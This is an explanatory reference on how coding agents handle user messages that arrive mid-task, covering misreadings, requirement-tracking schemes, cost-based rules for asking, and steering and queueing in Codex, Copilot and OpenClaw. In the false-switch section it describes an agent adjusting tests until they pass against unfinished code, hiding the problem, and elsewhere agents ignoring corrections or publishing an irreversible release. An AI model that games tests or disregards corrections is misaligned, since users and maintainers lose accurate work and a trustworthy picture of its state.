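# How coding agents handle a message sent in the middle of a task

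## What a mid-task message is and how it can be misread

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read files, edit code and run commands until it has done what its user asked. One request can take minutes or hours. Many agents accept typed input during that time, and a message the user sends before the agent finishes is a mid-task message. It may correct the current task, add to it, or concern something else. The agent has to work out which, often from one short sentence, and a wrong guess can introduce errors into the user's code.

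### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the conversation and controls when a new message reaches the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for its coding agent, uses "harness" in much the same sense. The model cannot open a file itself. It can only write a tool call, a request to run something such as a command, a file edit or a test, which the harness then runs.

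Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For a user who types "Refactor the authentication module to use sessions", the steps would be these:

1. The harness builds a prompt, the full text that the model will work from. It holds standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the working directory and, at the end, the user's request.
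2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which replies with a tool call, for example to print the file that checks passwords.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. With the file's contents now in front of it, the model asks for an edit, then for another file, then for a test run, and each result lengthens the prompt again.
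5. At some point the model replies with ordinary text and no tool call, such as "Authentication now uses sessions." The harness shows this to the user and hands back control.

All the work between the request and that closing message is one turn, which Bolin notes may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* instead counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn. Its worked example, fixing failing tests in auth.ts, takes four turns by Anthropic's count and one by Bolin's. Bolin's definition is the relevant one for mid-task messages because it covers the time the user spends waiting.

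Codex sends each request to the model afresh, so anything the model needs to know about the job has to be in the prompt. The prompt is a list of entries, and the harness normally adds new ones, including mid-task messages, only at the end. According to GitHub's documentation for developers who build on its Copilot agent, a message meant for the running turn is added as a new user message before the next model call. The original request may be sixty tool results further up, and no field marks the new message as an amendment to that request or a replacement for it. Even the label "user" is weak evidence that the user wrote an entry, since Codex's harness also uses it for the working directory and the name of the user's shell.

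The list cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the list with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary.

### Five messages to an agent at work

In an example from GitHub's documentation, the user first makes the request above, to refactor an authentication module (the code that establishes who a visitor is) to use sessions. With sessions, the server keeps a record of everyone who has logged in. The user then asks for JWT tokens instead, which are signed pieces of data that the visitor's browser carries, so the server doesn't need that record. GitHub also gives "After this, also fix the tests" as a typical later request.

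Suppose the agent is halfway through the task. It has moved the password checks from several files into one place, written a session store, edited the login page, and converted six of the site's eleven protected pages. Then one of five messages arrives.

| Message | Kind | What a competent colleague does |
|---|---|---|
| "use JWT tokens instead" | Revision | Swaps the session store for tokens, keeps the gathered password checks, converts all eleven pages |
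| "also fix the tests" | Addition | Finishes the refactoring and repairs the tests it broke |
| "leave the login page alone after all" | Withdrawal of part | Takes back the edits to the login page and continues with the rest |
| "which file holds the config?" | Side question | Answers in a line and keeps working |
| "write the release notes" | New task | Finishes the refactoring, then writes the notes as a separate piece of work |

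The revision, the addition and the withdrawal are updates. Each changes the task, which is the outcome the user currently wants, including every requirement still in force. After the JWT message, "use sessions" is no longer part of the task, although the words remain in the prompt. The side question doesn't change the task, and the release notes are a separate task. Researchers have defined finer categories of change, but these five kinds of message are enough to show what can go wrong.

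Anthropic advises users to treat Claude Code as "a capable colleague", and OpenAI has written part of that standard into Codex's instructions. Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, which compares two versions of those instructions, shows that the newer one added a paragraph on messages that arrive during work. Codex should follow the newest message if messages conflict, and otherwise its final answer must honor every request since the last turn. If the user asks for a status report, Codex should give it and then keep working unless the user asks for a pause. Before it finishes, Codex must also check that it is answering the newest request rather than an older one.

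The withdrawal needs the most care of the five. The user may have edited the login page too, and a colleague would undo only their own changes. Codex's instructions likewise forbid the agent from reverting changes it did not make. If the tokens cannot work without some change to that page, a colleague would say so before going further.

### False switch, false merge and ignored update

The names of the three mistakes are labels of convenience and not established terms.

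A false switch happens when an agent treats an update as a new task and drops or restarts the original work. An agent that takes "also fix the tests" for its new job stops after converting six of the eleven pages and turns to the test files, leaving part of the site on sessions and part on the old login code. Worse, it may adjust the tests until they pass against this mixture, which hides the problem from the next person who runs them. With "use JWT tokens instead", the agent may wipe its edits and start a token module from scratch, losing the password checks it had gathered along with the session store. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to include "no need to restart" when they add a requirement. It says that ambiguity on this point leads agents to discard finished work, but doesn't report how often this happens. A side question is not an update, but it can do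 similar harm if the agent answers it and ends its turn with five pages unconverted.

In a false merge, the agent treats a new task as an update to the old one and mixes the two. Here the agent mistakes the release notes for documentation of the refactoring. It describes only the authentication changes and commits the notes together with the half-converted pages, so the maintainer cannot accept the notes without the unfinished code. The agent can also apply the old task's requirements to the new one. Because the prompt still contains "leave the login page alone", it might leave a login-page repair out of the notes. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded a case of this kind in *Switch-SWE*, a benchmark in which agents work on several unfinished tasks. An agent working on Moto, a Python project, had a separate copy of the code for each task, but when it had to submit one task, it planned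 to collect changes from across the copies.

An ignored update is a correction that the agent receives but does not follow. The agent may say it is switching to JWT tokens but keep extending the session store, or it may make the switch and then return to the session store twenty steps later. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, describes an assistant that returns to earlier interpretations of the task after clear corrections and repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. This is one user's account, so it does not show how common the problem is.

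To the user, an ignored update can look the same as one the model has not yet received. If the harness is in the middle of a ten-minute test run, even a model that follows every instruction will do nothing about JWT tokens until the run ends. *Richard* (2026), a paper on a voice-controlled assistant for long tasks, addresses this by separating recording a revision from applying it. The system notes the change, lets the current attempt finish under the old request, and waits for the user's confirmation before carrying out the new version. This makes the update's status clearer, but the user has to take an extra step, and the current attempt keeps running on outdated requirements until it ends.

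False switches and false merges are opposite errors. An agent that assumed every message belonged to the current task would never make a false switch, but it would make a false merge whenever a new task arrived. A test made up entirely of updates would not reveal those false merges. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) presents a research agent whose training is meant to prevent both errors, so that it neither restarts all its work nor adds every message indiscriminately to its final report.

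### Why the wording often does not settle it

A user who sends "Now do the tests" while an agent is refactoring code could mean at least three things. The user may want the tests done after the refactoring is finished, instead of the refactoring, or as the next part of it. "Do" could also mean write, fix or run.

A word like "instead" is an unreliable signal because its effect depends on what it attaches to. In "use JWT tokens instead", it replaces one requirement of the current job, while in "write the release notes instead" it replaces the whole job. GitHub recommends queueing a message (holding it until the turn ends) when the user has thought of something else for the agent to do, and steering (delivering the message into the running turn) when it adds context to the current task. One of GitHub's queueing examples is "Now add migration scripts for the schema changes", sent during a refactoring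 of the database layer. Those scripts convert existing data to the new layout, and many developers would call a database refactoring incomplete without them. GitHub gives them a separate turn, even though they make sense only in light of the earlier work.

A message telling the agent to stop is just as ambiguous. *Richard* provides separate controls for ending the conversation, muting notifications and cancelling the work, so that the system does not have to guess what "stop" refers to. Cancelling does not undo what the agent has already written to outside systems. In the running example, "leave the login page alone" could mean "make no more edits there" or "put it back as it was", and only the second would undo the agent's earlier edits.

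According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's published rules for its models, explicit instructions take precedence over implied ones, and then later instructions take precedence over earlier ones of equal authority. This settles the choice between sessions and JWT tokens. It doesn't help with the release notes, which contradict nothing, and the agent can't apply it to "now do the tests" without first knowing whether there is a conflict.

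The effect of a message can also depend on when it is sent. In nanocode, a small terminal agent, a follow-up joins the current task if the model has another step to take and otherwise becomes the next task, as nanocode's *Interaction* explains. A delay of a few seconds can therefore change which task the message belongs to. The user may also be reacting to output that is already out of date. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose output keeps scrolling above the input box while the user types. By the time the model receives "not that file", it may be editing another one.

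The agent could ask what the user meant, but if the user is away, the work stops until they reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, suggests a prompt that has the model stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Otherwise the model should make a reasonable, reversible assumption and state it. For "now do the tests", that would usually mean finishing the refactoring and then turning to the tests, which fits two of the three readings and wastes some time under the third. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer.

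### Why long sessions make the problem more frequent

The longer a turn runs, the more time the user has for second thoughts. *KISS Sorcar* describes a common failure in long-running tasks, in which the user notices a misunderstanding or a missing constraint while the agent is already working. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex says that the model can work on its own for hours, and that compaction lets users continue longer in one conversation before starting another. If a user never starts a new conversation, separate tasks such as a refactoring, last week's bug and the release notes accumulate in the same prompt, and "the tests" could refer to any of them.

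Compaction can also remove instructions that still apply. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An instruction like "Leave the login page alone after all" is easy to lose this way. The agent can obey it for an hour, then edit the page again after compaction because the instruction is no longer in its prompt. Another risk is that the agent restarts the task. Codex's instructions tell the model to continue naturally after a compaction and not to start from scratch.

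*Switch-SWE* measures how much coding agents' performance can drop when one conversation contains several tasks. Chang and colleagues took 200 repair tasks from 19 Python projects and ran each twice with every agent. In one run, the agent received the task's requests in sequence. In the other, the same requests alternated with requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project, and only the final code for the main task counted. Across seven agents, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points, ranging from 6.0 to 15.0. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. The run records showed agents confusing the requirements of different tasks and losing track of their own progress. In one task on the Click library, the agent's work on a later extension left an earlier requirement unmet.

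Every request in the experiment named the directory it applied to, so the agents did not have to guess which task a message belonged to, yet their performance still dropped. The result is therefore relevant to false merges and lost requirements, but it does not show how often an agent mistakes an update for a new task. The requests also came one at a time and did not interrupt a turn. Chang and colleagues chose the main tasks partly by how earlier runs had gone, so the size of the drop may differ in everyday work.

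The interleaved sessions also had 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens, so it is hard to tell whether mixing tasks or the added length lowered the results. In a further experiment, the researchers added a filter that passed the model mainly the history relevant to the current task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then solved 42.5% of the interleaved tasks, up from 31.5%, and GLM-5.3 solved 46.5%, up from 43.0%. Results in the uninterrupted runs barely changed. Much of the loss for DeepSeek's model therefore came from how the harness presented the conversation, but the filter also shortens the prompt, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of mixing from that of length.

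## What a new message should change: categories and costs

Whether an agent has misread a message depends on what the message should have changed. Researchers have built several schemes for recording such changes, mostly for chat assistants. These schemes help once the meaning of a message is clear, but when it is unclear, the agent also has to weigh the harm of a false switch against that of a false merge.

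### Requirements with a status

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, models a conversation as a list of requirements that the user's messages keep changing, and calls the model an instruction state machine. Each entry holds the requirement, its source (the system, the user or the assistant), the turn in which it first appeared, and its scope. The scope can be the whole session, the current turn, the next few turns, or as long as some condition holds. Each entry also has one of six statuses:

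- Active: the requirement is in force.
- Superseded: a newer instruction has replaced it.
- Revoked: the user has withdrawn it.
- Expired: its scope has run out, as with a request that covered only one reply.
- Dormant: it depends on a condition that does not hold at the moment, such as "if a test fails, stop and tell me".
- Conflict: it has lost to an instruction from a higher-ranking source. In one of Yang's examples, a user asks for internal prices that the system's instructions forbid the assistant to quote.

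A message applies one or more of seven operations to the list. Add creates an active entry, Override replaces one, Revoke withdraws one, and Except suspends one for a limited time. Conditional creates an entry that stays dormant until its condition holds, and Expire retires an entry whose scope has ended. Reaffirm leaves the list unchanged. For example, a user who writes "yes, JWT tokens" an hour after asking for them has added no new work, so an agent that starts the token module again has made a false switch.

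The request in the running example has three requirements: refactor the authentication module, use sessions, and, by implication, convert the login page along with the rest. All three are active when one of the five messages arrives, and the first stays active whichever message it is.

| Message | Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "use JWT tokens instead" | Override | "use sessions" active | "use sessions" superseded, "use JWT tokens" active |
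| "also fix the tests" | Add | no entry for the tests | "fix the tests" active |
| "leave the login page alone after all" | Revoke and Add | "convert the login page" active | "convert the login page" revoked, "do not edit the login page" active |
| "which file holds the config?" | Add, for the current turn only | no entry for the question | "say which file holds the config" active, then expired |
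| "write the release notes" | Add | no entry for the notes | "write the release notes" active, in the same list as the refactoring |

The scheme works well for the revision and the addition, but less well for the withdrawal, because a status covers only what should hold from now on. A chat model writes each reply afresh, so it can drop a revoked requirement just by no longer following it. But a coding agent's earlier edits stay in the files, and the status "revoked" doesn't specify whether the agent should undo them.

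A larger gap in Yang's scheme is that it has no operation for starting a second task or setting the first one aside, and no field that assigns a requirement to a task. It therefore adds the release notes to the refactoring's list as another active entry, which can lead to a false merge.

A user can also make an exception to a rule, such as "skip the tests this once". Under Yang's scheme, the exception temporarily supersedes the rule about running tests, which then becomes active again. If an agent records the message as a withdrawal of the rule instead, it will never run the tests again. Yang built a check for this mistake into the program that maintains the list. In a chat, "this once" usually means the next reply. But a coding turn can contain dozens of test runs, so the same words could cover one run or the entire turn, and a scope counted in turns can't distinguish between them.

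Yang chose statuses over a priority ranking because a low-priority requirement still applies whenever nothing competes with it, while a superseded requirement should not apply at all. If "use sessions" merely ranked below "use JWT tokens", an agent could keep the session store for anything the tokens did not cover.

This separates two errors, omission (failing to meet an active requirement) and residue (a trace of a requirement that is superseded, revoked or expired). A false switch mostly causes omissions, such as the five unconverted pages. Ignoring the JWT message causes both errors, since the tokens are missing and the session store is still there. Checking for both errors can still miss a false merge. For example, an agent that writes release notes covering only authentication may have followed only active requirements but applied them to the wrong piece of work.

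Residue is also hard to detect when the old requirement was a prohibition. If an agent leaves the login page alone after the user lifts "do not edit the login page", it may still be following the old rule, or it may have had no reason to edit the page. Yang left such requirements, which made up 37.8% of the inactive entries, out of the residue score. A score like this can catch an agent that keeps building a session store, but it will miss one that keeps obeying a lifted prohibition.

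### Digressions and withdrawn requirements

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) covers part of what Yang's scheme lacks. Besides adding, amending and revoking requirements, users in the paper can digress to an unrelated request and later return to the task. In one example, a user asks for a summary in bullet points, adds a 100-word limit, asks for the bullets to be removed, and then asks about something else. When the user returns to the summary, they expect it to keep to the word limit without using bullets.

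The config question fits this pattern, except that a coding agent should answer the question and resume the task unprompted, whereas in Varshney and Yadav's conversations the user brings the assistant back to it. The release notes fit less well because the scheme keeps one list per conversation, with at most one active requirement of each kind. If the user wants a hundred-word summary of the refactoring and three hundred words of release notes, the list cannot hold both limits.

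A model can write a correct list of requirements and still disobey it. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write out the current requirements before each reply. On conversations like those in its training, the list was correct in 92% of turns. The model still followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules that the researchers could check, up from 11.0% before training. Further training, which mainly contrasted replies that followed a withdrawn rule with replies that did not, reduced this to 4.2%. Yang's models, trained to write a similar list and rewarded for obeying it, also improved on five public benchmarks. Varshney and Yadav's experiment measured ignored updates in chats about formatting rules, not how often a model confuses two tasks.

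Whether the agent should keep seeing withdrawn requirements is an open design question. *TokenMizer* (2026), which describes a memory system for long sessions, keeps replaced decisions in the history and hides those that are valid but no longer relevant. When a session resumes, the system shows cancelled decisions to the model as warnings, so that it does not adopt them again. Varshney and Yadav's results give some reason to doubt that warnings help. They gave the untrained Llama model a correct list with the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, and it followed 38.0% of the withdrawn rules. It followed 14.8% of them when the list had only active rules, and 13.0% when it had no list.

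Larger models may cope better with such warnings. Leaving out the old decision is also risky in code, because a half-built session store may still be in the project. If the agent's summary omits sessions, the agent could mistake those files for work it is supposed to finish.

### Labels for whole messages

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages more coarsely, by how each one relates to the user's previous message. Its 1,058 participants held 2,155 conversations with chatbots about tasks they chose. GPT-5.4 then gave every user message exactly one label.

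| Label | When it applies | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The message opens a conversation | 25.2% |
| Completely new request | It moves to an unrelated topic | 12.5% |
| Re-attempt or revision | It goes back to an earlier attempt, often to correct or clarify something | 2.9% |
| New variation | It approaches a related task from a different angle | 2.3% |
| Extension | It adds to the previous task or builds on it | 57.0% |

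"Also fix the tests" is an extension. "Use JWT tokens instead" could be a revision or a variation, since the user has changed the design without complaining about the attempt. There is no label for a withdrawal, so the login-page message would probably count as a revision. The config question might be an extension or a new request, depending on how closely the config relates to authentication. The release notes are a new request unless they describe the refactoring, in which case they might count as an extension.

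The labelling method would cause two problems in a coding session. First, GPT-5.4 compared each message only with the one immediately before it. If the user asks about the config and then writes "use JWT tokens instead", it would compare tokens with a config file and could mistake a clear revision for a change of subject. Second, each message gets only one label. "Use JWT tokens instead, and then write the release notes" contains an update and a new task, so a single label would omit one of them. Yang's scheme allows several operations per message and compares them with the whole list.

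On the other hand, Jin and colleagues' labels address whether the task is still the same, while Yang's operations assume that it is. An agent needs to settle that before working out which requirements have changed. But the labels assume that the user is reacting to a finished reply. Their definition of an extension implies that the previous response was useful but incomplete, while a mid-task message arrives before the agent has given its final response.

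### Choosing a reading by its cost

Suppose the agent still cannot tell whether a message is an update. The rule that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that the message is an update, S the cost of a false switch and M the cost of a false merge. Treating the message as an update is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)M on average. Treating it as a new task costs pS. The update reading is cheaper when (1 − p)M is less than pS, which is the same as

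p > M / (M + S).

A false switch might lead to 30 minutes of redone work, and a false merge to 10 minutes of separating two sets of changes. With these numbers, the agent should prefer the update reading to the new-task reading whenever p, the probability that the message is an update, is above 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. The agent can also ask, which might take 3 minutes of the user's attention and delay. At p = 0.8, the update reading wastes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average and the new-task reading 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the agent should make the update without asking. At p = 0.5, the two readings waste 5 and 15 minutes on average, both more than the 3 minutes for a question, so the agent should ask.

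Rules of this form are much older than coding agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was above both. The thresholds depended on how much harm a wrong choice would do. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening it was higher in that case.

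Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week. An agent told to "now do the tests" could likewise start by running the existing ones, which is useful whether the user wants them run, repaired or extended.

"Now do the tests" has more than two readings, and the user's answer to a question may not make clear which one they meant. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. The agent estimates how well its best action would serve the user now, and how well the best action after each possible answer would, weighted by the probability of that answer. It asks only if the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking. With two readings and a reliable answer, the gain is the smaller of (1 − p)M and pS. That is 2 minutes at p = 0.8,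 which doesn't justify a 3-minute question, and 5 minutes at p = 0.5, which does.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Each task began with an underspecified request, so the results do not show how well the method would classify a message that arrives during the work. The method also relies on the model's own probability estimates, so a model that is confidently wrong about a message will not ask for clarification.

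Excluding first requests, about one in six messages in Jin and colleagues' data was completely new. This suggests a rough starting value for p of about 0.8, before the agent looks at the wording. Their users were chatting and had usually read a full reply before writing again, so coding users who interrupt an agent may behave differently.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also tends to favor treating a new message as an update. When it is hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible, using cues such as the time between messages. This default makes sense if mistaking a follow-up for a new subject does more harm than the reverse. The time cue is less useful for long coding tasks, because a user may come back after three hours to correct a job that is still running. This rule is not among the main changes that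 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 18, 2026 revision of the Spec.

### Making mistakes cheaper

An agent can also reduce the time lost when it mistakes an update for a new task. Before starting what looks like a new task, it can save its edits on a separate branch, along with the current requirements and a note of what remains. If the message turns out to have been an update, the agent restores the branch and continues. Suppose this reduces S from 30 minutes to 5. At p = 0.5, treating the message as new now loses 2.5 minutes on average, which is less than the 3 minutes for a question. This saves no time if the agent never returns to the old task. The saved requirements matter as much as the code, because an agent that restores only the files may resume building the session store.

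The agent can reduce M, which parking does not affect, by keeping the edits for each request in separate commits (saved sets of changes), so that the user can accept the release notes without the refactoring. If this lowers M to 2 minutes, treating the message as an update loses only 1 minute on average at p = 0.5, and again the agent does not need to ask.

Irreversible actions have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent takes "write the release notes" as the last step of the refactoring and publishes a release with five pages unconverted. Repairing the damage might take ten hours, so M is 600 minutes. At p = 0.8, acting on the update reading then adds 120 minutes on average. Even at p = 0.99 it adds 6 minutes, twice as much as asking.

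| Situation | Treat as new | Ask | Treat as update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old work dropped (S = 30, M = 10) | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.7 | p above 0.7 |
| Old work parked (S = 5, M = 10) | p below 0.6 | p from 0.6 to 0.7 | p above 0.7 |
| False merge publishes a release (S = 30, M = 600) | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.995 | p above 0.995 |

Publishing could do serious harm, not the message itself, so an agent can draft the notes at little risk and ask just before the release. OpenAI similarly advises in the Spec that when the user's goals are unclear, the model should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Before an irreversible step, the model may back up the current state or do a trial run.

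The timing of a question affects its value in less dramatic cases too. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, shows that a question has no value as information if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it may do, or the value of its next actions. If the agent would convert the remaining five pages under every plausible reading of "also fix the tests", it can finish them before asking what the user meant. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when agents should seek clarification, notes that existing theories all predict that a question's value depends on its timing.

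A question will also probably take more than three minutes if the user is away. In that case, at p = 0.5, the agent would do better to set aside the refactoring and start on the new request. The rule also leaves out the effect of frequent questions on the user. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything, and such a user could approve the release with the five unconverted pages.

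## How a message reaches an agent that is already working

A message that arrives during a model call has to wait before it can enter the prompt. Coding agents handle this in different ways, as their documentation and code changes show. The differences matter most when the turn ends just before the message would have reached the model, and when the model has already requested tool calls that the message makes pointless.

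### Steering a GPT-6 response

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released mid-turn steering on September 3, 2026 for its Responses API, which lets other programs use its models. The feature requires a GPT-6 model and a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send data at any time.

Suppose a harness has asked the model to plan the refactoring, and the user asks for JWT tokens while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes what happens next:

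1. The harness has started a response with a response.create event and received an ID for it. It now sends a response.steer event with that ID and the user's text. The event has no room for anything else, so it cannot change the model's tools or settings.
2. The API replies with response.steer.accepted. This means only that the message is in a queue. The model has not necessarily seen it.
3. The model finishes the output item it is working on, such as a paragraph of text or a tool call. Any hosted tools already at work, meaning tools that run on OpenAI's side, also finish.
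4. The response ends with the status "incomplete" and the reason "steered". If it happens to finish normally first, it keeps the status "completed".
5. The API creates a second response, called a continuation, with the user's message in its prompt.

OpenAI warns developers to keep reading events after the first response ends. A harness that stopped there would show the user a plan for sessions but not the one for tokens. The continuation inherits the original settings, but limits on tokens and tool calls apply to each response separately. A steered request can therefore exceed a limit that a developer set to cap its cost.

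Steering "preserves completed work", according to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*. This is useful for the gathered password checks but less useful for the session store.

The automatic continuation happens only if the model is not waiting for something from the harness. A coding agent often is, because file edits and test runs usually take place on the user's machine. The response then ends with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, and a new response.create event returns the result. A single turn can contain many such responses. If a steering message is waiting, the API holds it until the result arrives, and can send a response.steer.pending event listing what it still needs. The same applies when the model needs the user's approval for an action, so a correction does not reach the model until the user answers the approval request.

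Once the harness returns the tool result, the server places the steering message before that result. The model's input then contains its request for a test run, the steering message "use JWT tokens instead", and the test results, in that order. The harness can also add another user message after the results, as in OpenAI's example.

Steering can also fail, for instance because the model does not support it or too many messages are already waiting. The API then returns the text and will not apply it later, so the harness has to decide whether to send it again. A lost connection is harder to handle because queued messages exist only on that connection. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own record of steering messages and compare it with the conversation before resending any. Without that check, the harness might lose a correction or send it twice, and the model might take the second copy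 as a request for more work.

### Why Codex separated steering from starting a turn

Codex runs as a server that editors and other clients connect to. Until February 2026, the Codex app steered a running turn by sending turn/start, the request that normally begins a new one. In *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, Lin (2026) gave three reasons for introducing a separate request.

One was that the client received a new turn ID, although the agent's output and approval requests still carried the old one. Another was that settings in the request, such as the model, working directory or sandbox (the limits on what the agent may touch), applied only from the next real turn. A user who tightened the sandbox while sending a correction would have left the agent working under the old limits.

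The third reason was a race between the client and the server. The client might show a turn as active when the server had already completed it. The user's correction would then start a new turn, while the client treated it as steering. Lin considered this particularly likely when the server ran on a different machine.

The new request, turn/steer, adds text to the active turn and returns an error if no turn is active. It does not accept settings. The client can include the ID of the turn the message is meant for, and the server then rejects the message if a different turn is active. Suppose the user sends "leave the login page alone after all" just after the refactoring has ended and a queued request for release notes has started. If the client included the refactoring turn's ID, it gets an error and can ask the user what to do. Otherwise, the server adds the message to the release-notes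 turn, which could cause a false merge.

Lin made the ID optional. OpenAI's later developer documentation, *Codex App Server*, tells developers to include it. It also describes a separate request, turn/interrupt, for stopping a turn.

In Codex's terminal program, pressing Enter sends a message as steering, and pressing Tab queues it (Ibrahim, *Make steer stable by default*). The program keeps the two kinds of message separate after the user sends them. If the user interrupts the turn, it returns all undelivered messages to the input box, with the steering messages first (Cunningham, 2026, *tui*). The user can edit them before sending them again. This is sensible because a message like "also convert the logout page" may not make sense once the work it refers to has stopped.

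Codex does not accept steering during code reviews or manual compactions, according to OpenClaw's *Codex queue steering and feedback upload*, which was written for an agent that can run on top of Codex. Automatic compaction during a normal turn does not block steering, and Codex keeps the message until it next calls the model.

OpenAI made a different choice in its Agents API, a service built on Codex's harness that entered public beta on September 10, 2026. A client there sends the same kind of event whether or not the agent is busy. The message steers the active turn if there is one and starts a new turn if the session is idle. The client avoids the error but can no longer require that a message apply to one particular turn. The Agents API handles repeated messages better than a bare WebSocket connection. The client attaches a key to each message and reuses it when retrying, so a retry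 does not count as a new instruction.

### Copilot's two modes

In GitHub's software development kit for Copilot, which lets developers build the Copilot agent into their own programs, the client chooses a mode for each message. A message sent as "immediate" steers the agent during its current turn, while one sent as "enqueue" waits in a queue until that turn ends. If the agent is idle, a message sent in either mode starts a turn.

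GitHub keeps steered and queued messages in separate lists. Queued messages wait until the turn ends and then run in the order they arrived, each in its own turn. If the turn ends while a steered message is still waiting, that message moves to the front of the queue.

The message's position in the queue matters if the user has already queued "write the release notes" and then steers with "use JWT tokens instead" a moment too late. At the front of the queue, the correction runs before the agent writes the notes, so they can describe tokens. Otherwise, the agent would write notes about sessions before it reached the correction.

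GitHub recommends steering when the agent is about to make a mistake. This works only if the model has not yet requested the tool call that would cause the damage, because GitHub says a call the agent has already committed to will finish before the steering message takes effect. Steering cannot stop a harmful command that is already running, so the user needs another way to do that. GitHub also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests stopping the turn and starting again if the change of direction is large.

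### OpenClaw's four modes

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use through chat services such as Discord and Telegram. Its users often send several short messages in a row, and sometimes more than one person writes to the same agent. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes four modes for handling messages that arrive during a turn.

| Mode | What happens to "also fix the tests" |
|---|---|
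| steer | It joins the running turn if that turn can accept it |
| followup | It waits, then starts its own turn |
| collect | It waits, then shares one turn with other waiting messages |
| interrupt | It stops the running turn and starts a new one |

The interrupt mode works better for a correction, such as "use JWT tokens instead", than for an addition, such as "also fix the tests". When the user sends the addition, the harness stops the refactoring with five pages unconverted and starts a new turn with the request about tests. The model can still see the earlier conversation and may return to the pages, but the harness has already stopped the original task, which is half of a false switch.

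Collect carries the opposite risk. If "also fix the tests" and "write the release notes" are both waiting, the model may receive them together and treat them as one job. But the mode helps a user who has spread one correction over three messages. OpenClaw combines only compatible messages, and a message from Discord and one from Telegram still get separate turns.

In steer mode, OpenClaw's own runtime can deliver waiting messages one at a time or all together. When OpenClaw runs on Codex, it waits for a short pause in the user's typing, then sends the waiting messages in order of arrival as a single turn/steer request.

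A message from a second person also joins the running turn, unless the operator has switched this off. In OpenClaw's example, Bob writes while the agent is working for Alice. The turn keeps Alice's permissions, so Bob can influence actions he would not be allowed to take himself. If the setting is off, Bob's message is queued for a separate turn, which runs with his own permissions.

### When the turn ends first

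Suppose the agent has converted all eleven pages and is writing "Authentication now uses sessions" when the user sends "use JWT tokens instead". All four systems have a rule for a message that arrives just too late for the current turn.

Copilot and OpenClaw use the message to start the next turn. OpenClaw does this even if the old turn is still cleaning up. Codex rejects the message, and the client has to decide whether to send it as a new turn. With response.steer, a response that finishes before the message takes effect stays complete, but the API can still create a continuation. In that case, the user sees a finished answer about sessions followed by a second response about tokens.

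An automatic new turn is convenient for a clear revision, because the user wants tokens either way and the whole conversation is still in the prompt. An error is safer if the message depends on what the agent was doing at the time, as "skip that one" does. With Codex, the client can check with the user, but it can also resend the message as a new turn without asking.

If a model request fails while a steering message is waiting, OpenClaw retries the original request, possibly with another model, and then runs the steering message as a separate turn. This prevents an added request like "also fix the tests" from replacing the refactoring. It works less well for a correction like "use JWT tokens instead", because the agent may finish the work with sessions before it receives it.

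### Tool calls the model has already requested

A model can ask for several tool calls in one reply. If a message arrives while the harness is running them, the harness can run the remaining calls or skip them.

When OpenClaw runs tool calls in parallel, it starts them all together and skips none if a message arrives. When it runs them one after another, it always starts the first, then checks for messages before each later call. If a message is waiting, OpenClaw skips the remaining calls and adds a placeholder result for each, indicating that the tool did not run. The message follows these results in the prompt.

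This rule is newer than the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, in which the harness ran every call in the reply before delivering a message. In the current version, the harness still always runs the first call, so that the agent carries out at least part of a new plan before a message can cancel the rest.

According to OpenClaw, Codex checks for new messages between model calls, so it should run all the tool calls in the model's current reply before it picks up a message. GitHub promises only that Copilot will complete a tool call it has already committed to. But Copilot adds the message just before the next model request, which suggests that it runs the reply's other tool calls first too.

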